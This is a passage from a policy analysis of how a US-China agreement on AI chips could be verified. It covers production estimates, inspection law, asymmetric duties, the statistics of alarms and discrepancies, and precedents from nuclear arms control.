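An outsider can estimate an upper limit on Chinese production more easily than on American production, because few Chinese foundries can make advanced processors and few Chinese companies can make HBM. Export controls have also given American agencies a reason to watch all of them for years.

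The limit is also low. Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year. If Epoch AI's usual factor-of-two range applies, the true figure for that quarter could be between 1.4 million and 2.8 million, a range wider than Huawei's total output for 2026.

Scarcity also makes hiding chips expensive. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted it can't keep up with demand. To match the example firm's secret site, Huawei would need about 20,000 Ascend 950DTs, which it could otherwise sell for about 5 billion yuan (about $760 million), compared with the $123 million the example firm paid. A government might accept Huawei's higher cost, but a company acting alone would be giving up a lot of revenue.

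The memory limit doesn't apply to half of Huawei's chips, the 950PRs, which use memory closer to the kind in phones and laptops. CXMT makes that memory in large quantities. A verifier who counted only HBM stacks would miss 750,000 chips with more than 40 percent of Huawei's computing capacity. The 950PR and 950DT also contain the same processor die, so a foundry's records don't show which of the two a die will become. Huawei could declare a batch as 950PRs and package some of the dies with smuggled HBM, which would make them better suited to many kinds of AI work. Inspectors would have to look at the finished packages to detect this.

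The HBM limit will also loosen. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's monthly HBM production to grow from 30,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that by 2028 Huawei could make chips equivalent to about a million H100s a year using only Chinese HBM. By then a verifier would probably need regular access to CXMT's factories, because outside estimates of a larger and more varied industry would have wider margins of error.

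### Whose records sit in which country

The best records of American in-house chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, outside Washington's direct control, which makes them useful to China. But South Korea is an American ally and Taiwan depends on American weapons, so Beijing could reasonably suspect them of helping Washington hide chips. TSMC is also moving some production to Arizona, which will bring part of the evidence under American law.

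For Chinese chips, the US would have to rely on factories that Beijing can give orders to, except when checking older hardware. TSMC knows how many wafers it sold to Sophgo, and Samsung and SK Hynix know how much HBM they shipped to Chinese buyers before the controls. Their records could put a better limit on estimates of Huawei's stockpile than anything Huawei declared. Taiwan and South Korea would therefore be important for checking both sides, though neither government is part of the current talks.

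### What the law allows inspectors to do

The US Constitution protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. The law Congress passed to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires inspectors to have either consent or a warrant. A judge can grant a warrant without evidence of a crime, but a company that contested it could delay an inspection for longer than the 12 hours that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows. The freeze on moving chips would have to apply while the court decided.

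The same American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The Senate also insisted that no chemical sample leave the country for analysis. If the Senate attached the same condition to a chip agreement, inspectors couldn't send a TPU to a laboratory in a third country for scanning. American developers would then need a laboratory in the United States that Chinese experts could trust.

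Chinese law restricts companies more than it restricts the government. A 2021 law bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval, and a 2023 revision of the espionage law covers documents and data related to national security. An employee who showed an inspector a list of racks could be in serious trouble unless the government had clearly authorized it. Beijing could give that authorization faster than Washington could pass a law, but it could withdraw it just as fast, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to object.

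Foreign inspectors already work in China. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how the IAEA inspects facilities there alongside two Chinese agencies, both within ministries led by the Communist Party. According to the essay, truly independent regulators are unrealistic in China, but competence, transparency and oversight are achievable. This is encouraging for routine visits to declared sites. It is weaker evidence about searches for secret ones, because China is a recognized nuclear power and chooses which civilian facilities to open.

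The closest precedent for inspecting company records is a dispute over audits. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the inspectors review the auditors' files in Hong Kong. The arrangement covers Alibaba's auditor but not Huawei, which has no American listing. The dispute suggests that China will open sensitive files when explicitly threatened with a loss.

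Neither the US nor China has an obvious agency to host chip inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with a stake in AI safety and finds that none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of advanced AI.

### Identical duties or equal assurance

An agreement that imposed identical duties on both countries, such as the same declarations and the same number of inspections, would give the two sides very different levels of assurance. It would, however, be the simplest agreement, look fair, and be easy to explain to a legislature.

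Suppose the parties want a 95 percent chance of detecting that 10,000 H100-equivalents are missing. Those chips would make up 0.1 percent of an American fleet equal to 10 million H100s, and 1 percent of a Chinese fleet a tenth that size. If the register still lists racks for the missing chips, and all racks are equally powerful, inspectors would have to open about 3,000 randomly chosen racks in the United States but only 300 in China. If the agreement let them open 300 in each country, the chance of finding a falsely listed rack would be 95 percent in China and 26 percent in the United States.

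Supplier records have the opposite problem, because China would learn more than the United States from a rule requiring every foundry to report its output. The United States would need inspectors or cameras inside Chinese factories to be as confident in the numbers.

Equal assurance would therefore require different duties:

| Question | Heavier duty for the US | Heavier duty for China |
|---|---|---|
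| How many chips exist? | Persuading TSMC and the memory makers to open their records | Permanent monitoring of foundries, memory makers and packaging plants |
| What was in stock beforehand? | Listing chips and parts held by design partners | Listing old foreign dies and memory, including smuggled parts |
| Who has the chips? | Separating Google's sales and Amazon's tenants | Separating Huawei's and T-Head's buyers, who also make declarations |
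| Are the declared chips there? | More inspections, because the fleet is larger | Fewer inspections, but firm guarantees of access |
| Are there secret sites? | Limits on exemptions for classified sites | Stronger protection for whistleblowers |

This approach fits the existing research reasonably well. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so if one layer works badly in one country, another layer could make up for it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published in November 2026 by twelve scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For an in-house fleet, that could mean replacing "Google is acting responsibly" with "Google received 800,000 TPUs last quarter."

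Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. A chip agreement could combine them differently in each country. In the United States, oversight could build on existing audits and securities law. In China, where outsiders have less reason to trust the auditor, the agreement could rely more on technical proof, such as rerunning logged work, and on equipment built into factories and data centers. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. Still, it is a useful sign that Chinese and American scholars can agree on a common vocabulary.

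It would be hard to get the US and China to accept different duties. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. China could see a treaty that put foreign inspectors in its factories but not in American ones as such a deal. Talks between the two countries already take place amid accusations of AI theft (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), and each government would suspect that the other had chosen the duties to learn its secrets.

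One way around this is a single rule that has different effects at different plants. The agreement could require someone outside the control of the developer's government to confirm every count of new chips, and require international inspectors to stay at any plant where no such person exists. Under this rule, both SMIC and an Intel factory that made accelerators for Microsoft would get resident inspectors. The INF Treaty did something similar by letting each side monitor one of the other's factories.

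The parties would also need a common measure of assurance, or each would insist that it had conceded more. The most sensible measure is the number of H100-equivalents that a determined government could probably still hide. Estimating it would take some guesswork, particularly about whistleblowers and intelligence, and the two sides would argue over the estimate every year. They would have to revise the duties anyway as CXMT's output grows, because an inspection plan designed for China's 2026 fleet would be too weak for the fleet it could have in 2030.

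## Deciding whether a discrepancy is a violation

A verifying body that tracks a million chips will find discrepancies every year, even if nobody cheats, because of mistyped serial numbers and mismatched delivery dates. It has to distinguish these mistakes from evidence of a secret site, and two governments that distrust each other have to accept its conclusion.

The governments also have to agree on who decides whether a discrepancy is a violation. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often confuse. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from civilian programs in good time. Under an arms control treaty, the parties themselves judge whether the other side is complying. A chip agreement could combine the two, with international inspectors establishing the facts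 and governments deciding whether those facts amount to a violation. If inspectors had to make that decision too, they might hesitate to report a few missing racks, because doing so could mean accusing a superpower of a violation.

### From an anomaly to a finding

Suppose suppliers report delivering 1,034,240 chips to the example firm, and inspectors find 1,024,000. The 10,240 missing chips are exactly enough to fill the secret site from earlier sections, but the gap could also have an innocent explanation. The table shows one possible investigation.

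| Step | Result | Chips unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the totals | Suppliers delivered more than inspectors found | 10,240 |
| Recheck the data | 3,840 chips were in transit on the day of the count and have since arrived | 6,400 |
| Ask the firm | It says it sold 3,200 and has 3,200 in a warehouse it forgot to declare | 6,400 |
| Visit the warehouse under managed access | Inspectors find 2,560 | 3,840 |
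| Compare independent evidence | The buyer declared 3,200 chips with matching serial numbers | 640 |
| Report to the governments | 640 chips are missing and nobody knows where they are | 640 |

The firm's explanation gives inspectors something to check, but it doesn't reduce the number of unexplained chips, because a firm with a secret site would also have an explanation ready.

Baker and colleagues recommend a similar escalation. The verifying body would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission where experts from both sides can clear up misunderstandings. If that failed, it would investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by sampling more of its racks. It could then ask for tests that reveal more than usual, or for permission to let more people examine the firm's declarations. Close investigations would take the firm time and effort,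 so it would have a reason to keep tidy records.

The final report should list the firm's failings separately. The firm forgot the warehouse, so its declaration was incomplete, but inspectors have now counted the chips there. The 640 missing chips are more serious, though the records would look the same whether a shipment was lost or the chips were stolen.

### How much an alarm proves

Serial numbers can settle a question, but much of the evidence will be weaker, such as a power reading or an estimate from sales figures. Suppose 5 percent of firms are cheating, and a test raises an alarm for 90 percent of the cheats and 10 percent of the honest firms. Out of 1,000 firms, 50 cheat, and 45 of those set off the alarm. So do 95 of the 950 honest ones. The chance that a firm with an alarm is cheating is therefore

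45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32 percent.

Although the test is right 90 percent of the time, an alarm is twice as likely to be false as true.

Suppose inspectors give these 140 firms a second test, with the same error rates but unrelated causes of error. On average, it raises an alarm for 40.5 of the 45 cheats and 9.5 of the 95 honest firms, so the chance that a firm with two alarms is cheating is 40.5 ÷ 50, or 81 percent. If the second test raises no alarm, the chance drops back to 5 percent.

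These results depend heavily on the initial 5 percent, which nobody can measure:

| Suspicion beforehand | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

A trusting government and a suspicious one could reach very different conclusions from the same two alarms. Even if they never agree on how suspicious to be, they could agree in advance on how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

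The second alarm is much weaker evidence if it shares a source with the first. Suppose two research groups both start from Broadcom's revenue and conclude that Google received 100,000 more TPUs than it declared. If Broadcom earned more from networking chips than the groups assumed, both estimates would be too high for the same reason. If the second group always repeats the first group's mistake, the chance of a violation stays at 32 percent. If the first group has raised an alarm, and the second also raises one 80 percent of the time when the developer is honest and 95 percent of the time when it is not, the chance rises only to 36 percent.

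A count of memory stacks or a technician's report would be a much better second source of evidence, because an error in Broadcom's revenue figure wouldn't affect either. Inspectors should record where each estimate's main inputs came from before they count it as independent evidence. Reports from two suppliers under the same government may not be independent.

The more often inspectors repeat a test, the more false alarms they should expect. If they used a test with a 10 percent false alarm rate at each of the firm's ten sites every quarter, an honest firm could expect four false alarms a year. To keep the chance of even one false alarm a year down to 5 percent, each test would need a false alarm rate of about 0.13 percent. Inspectors could raise the threshold for an alarm, but they would then miss more violations. A better approach is to use sensitive tests to choose where to investigate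 and rely on other evidence to decide whether a violation occurred.

### The size that matters and the time to find it

The IAEA considers 8 kilograms of plutonium a significant quantity, roughly what a first bomb might need, and aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month. The think tank FDD (2017) notes that the agency assesses quantity and timeliness separately, and in practice gives more weight to quantity.

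Quantity and time are harder to separate for chips, because a small group can do the same work as a large one if it runs for longer. This table assumes the example firm's chips running at 40 percent of peak speed:

| Missing chips | Racks | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 15 months | 124 years |
| 640 | 10 | 45 days | 12 years |
| 10,240 | 160 | 2.8 days | 9 months |
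| 51,200 | 800 | 14 hours | 57 days |

The 640 chips would therefore be an urgent problem under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations and a minor one under a limit of 10^26. An agreement could define a significant number of chips as the number that could break its limit before the parties could respond:

significant number = limit ÷ (operations per chip per second × utilization × seconds needed to respond)

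With 90 days to respond, this gives about 32,000 chips for a limit of 10^26 and about 320 for a limit of 10^24. The parties would have to revise the figure as chips became faster and developers learned to do more with the same amount of computing.

Baker and colleagues point out that most checks can be made faster by doing them more often, at a roughly proportional cost. But saving a few hours matters little if diplomats then need days to discuss the result. If the investigation of the 10,240 chips took 26 days, a secret site with that many chips could perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in that time. The steps should therefore run in parallel when the gap is large, with inspectors traveling to the site while accountants recheck the data.

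The size of a discrepancy shouldn't be the only test. Ten racks behind a false wall are better evidence of bad intent than 100 racks in a forgotten warehouse, and a firm that hid those ten may have hidden others.

### What a false accusation costs

If the verifying body is worried enough, it could demand that the firm switch off its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest such a pause as an emergency measure. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price they use for an H100, switching off the whole fleet would cost about $49 million a day. A pause at one site would cost a tenth of that, but it would stop a secret run only if the run was at that site.

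A false accusation can also destroy the agreement or even help cause a war. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives another explanation for Iraq's behavior, which is that inspectors' visits could have helped someone plan a coup even if they found no weapons. The most disputed sites included palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programs also protected him. The US was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

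Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could presume that a state refusing to cooperate has committed a violation, since a cheat could otherwise avoid being caught by refusing inspections. But the Iraqi case is a reason to treat a refusal as weaker evidence than it seems. If 90 percent of cheats and 30 percent of honest states would refuse a particular visit, a refusal raises the probability that a state is cheating from 5 percent to only 14 percent. It would be wiser to make refusal a separate breach with a fixed penalty, and still require the state to answer the original question another way.

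### When access reveals weakness

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to support a general argument. An arms control agreement has to make each side's compliance visible, but the access needed for this may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches. The first state will keep its promise only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

This leaves out a discount for future gains. The symbols mean:

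- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet.
- S is what the two sides together gain from having a deal.
- G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after getting caught.
- k is the cost of the effort.

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 0.5, in arbitrary units. Monitoring then has to detect at least 17 percent of attempts in each period. If success were worth 60 instead of 30, monitoring would have to detect at least 50 percent. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would put a very high value on success, so its rival would need very good monitoring.

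Access also has an upper limit. The more the watching state learns, the better able it is to win a conflict, and at some point it would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. The watched state won't allow that much access, so a deal is possible only if the least access that would deter cheating is still safe for the state that grants it. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only compliance, the two sides could always make a deal, and the monitoring would never need to be perfect.

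The historical cases fit this quite well. In the 1920s the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build them in plain view. They failed to agree on limits for air and land forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard." A chip count could similarly reveal how far behind China is.

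In the INF talks of the early 1980s, the US proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower access, including the railcar scanner at Votkinsk. The scanner measured the second stage of each missile because, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes, the banned and permitted missiles had identical first stages.

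### Three inspections or seven

Talks on banning nuclear tests had run into the same conflict two decades earlier. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the Soviets proposed three inspections a year, while the Americans suggested 20, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies." By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets said they might accept two or three.

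A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two conversations, without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets apparently concluded that the US would accept two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy accepting two to four, and Kennedy replied that this wasn't the American offer.

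Khrushchev had more than one reason for his objections. In a July 1962 cable quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the US ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but thought that concealing "his relative weakness" was probably more important to him.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The exact number settled little. If there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a test, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven a 7 percent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but a cheat might still have escaped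 detection with either number.

In July 1963 Khrushchev refused all inspections. The treaty signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. Negotiators who can't agree on access to data centers may similarly have to settle for limits that each side can check from outside. Those limits would not cover smaller sites.

### Better monitoring and more suspicion

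Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that the problem could get worse as monitoring improves. He imagines an agreement under which the US and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors might study a developer's chips, network traffic and workloads. In doing so, they could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power and which data centers work for its intelligence agencies.

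A developer that feared spying would restrict the data it provided, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country would use that doubt to demand more access, which would make the developer more worried about spying. Better AI analysis could detect more violations, but it could also extract more secrets from the same data. A government would have to consider what a rival that kept the records might learn from them years later.

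Daley shows how opponents can use a real technical weakness to block a deal. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavern. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that made this easy and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of muffling a test and the serious consequences of getting caught. Opponents of a chip agreement could use the possibility of an underwater data center in the same way.

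Some researchers think technology can ease the conflict. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have checked, where programs could examine confidential records without exposing them. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that hardware verification features could confirm complex claims about AI without revealing sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying, but warn that a rival might infiltrate it. A trusted computer could do part of the monitor's job, and both sides could inspect its program beforehand.

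In principle, such a check could release a single yes or no. Baker and colleagues warn that outputs of even a few kilobytes might leak algorithms or small amounts of data. If the example firm gave one yes or no a day for each of its 16,000 racks, the answers would total 2 kilobytes a day, or 730 kilobytes a year. They would usually carry much less information than this, because nearly all of them would be yes. But a verifier that could choose its questions might learn much more, so the parties should fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them.

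Individually harmless answers can reveal more when combined. Daley expects that a series of reports could show the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that outage records could show how reliable a country's chips are. Outage records pose a greater risk for in-house chips, because competitors have few other ways to learn how often those chips fail. Encryption can protect data, but it can't hide what inspectors see when they visit a building to count its racks.

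Daley therefore wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore what they don't need. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that the same approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He wants governments, companies and independent scientists to test monitoring tools before negotiating positions harden. These tests could also provide realistic error rates to replace the invented 90 and 10 percent in the alarm example.

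### Correction, suspension and withdrawal

Firms and inspectors should resolve most discrepancies cooperatively. The example firm would register its warehouse, search for the 640 chips and accept extra inspections for a year. This keeps the inspectors in place and encourages other firms to report their own mistakes. But a cheating firm would also prefer this response, because it could apologize each time it was caught with ten missing racks and take another ten the next quarter.

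NIPP (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process, and that it keeps honoring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This has some merit. The US publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but didn't leave until 2019. Baker and colleagues suggest imposing partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state can't combine many small violations into a large one. For example, if the firm can't find some of its chips, it could lose the right to install an equal number of new ones until it finds them.

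Suspension puts more pressure on the accused. Daley mentions suspending access to each other's markets, and the parties could also require a pause at the suspect site. They should stop trade before they stop inspections, because they need inspectors to find out whether the violation has ended. Governments don't always follow that order. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and how this left the US with less information about Russian forces.

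A suspension should require stronger evidence than an inspection. A 32 percent chance of cheating easily justifies a visit, because a visit is a small burden and can clear the firm. If the parties suspended firms at an 81 percent chance of cheating, about one suspension in five would punish an honest firm. A short pause at one site might be reasonable at that level, if it ended automatically unless inspectors found more evidence.

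A state may refuse to join an agreement it cannot leave. The US insisted on a withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban and gave up an exception for peaceful explosions to get it. That treaty requires three months' notice, but 51,200 hidden chips could reach 10^26 operations in 57 days, so a chip agreement would need a shorter notice period for serious violations. Inspections would need to continue until that period ended.

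Leaving the agreement would also free the other side from its limits. The example firm's secret site would need about nine months to perform 10^26 operations, while its declared fleet could do it in under three days.
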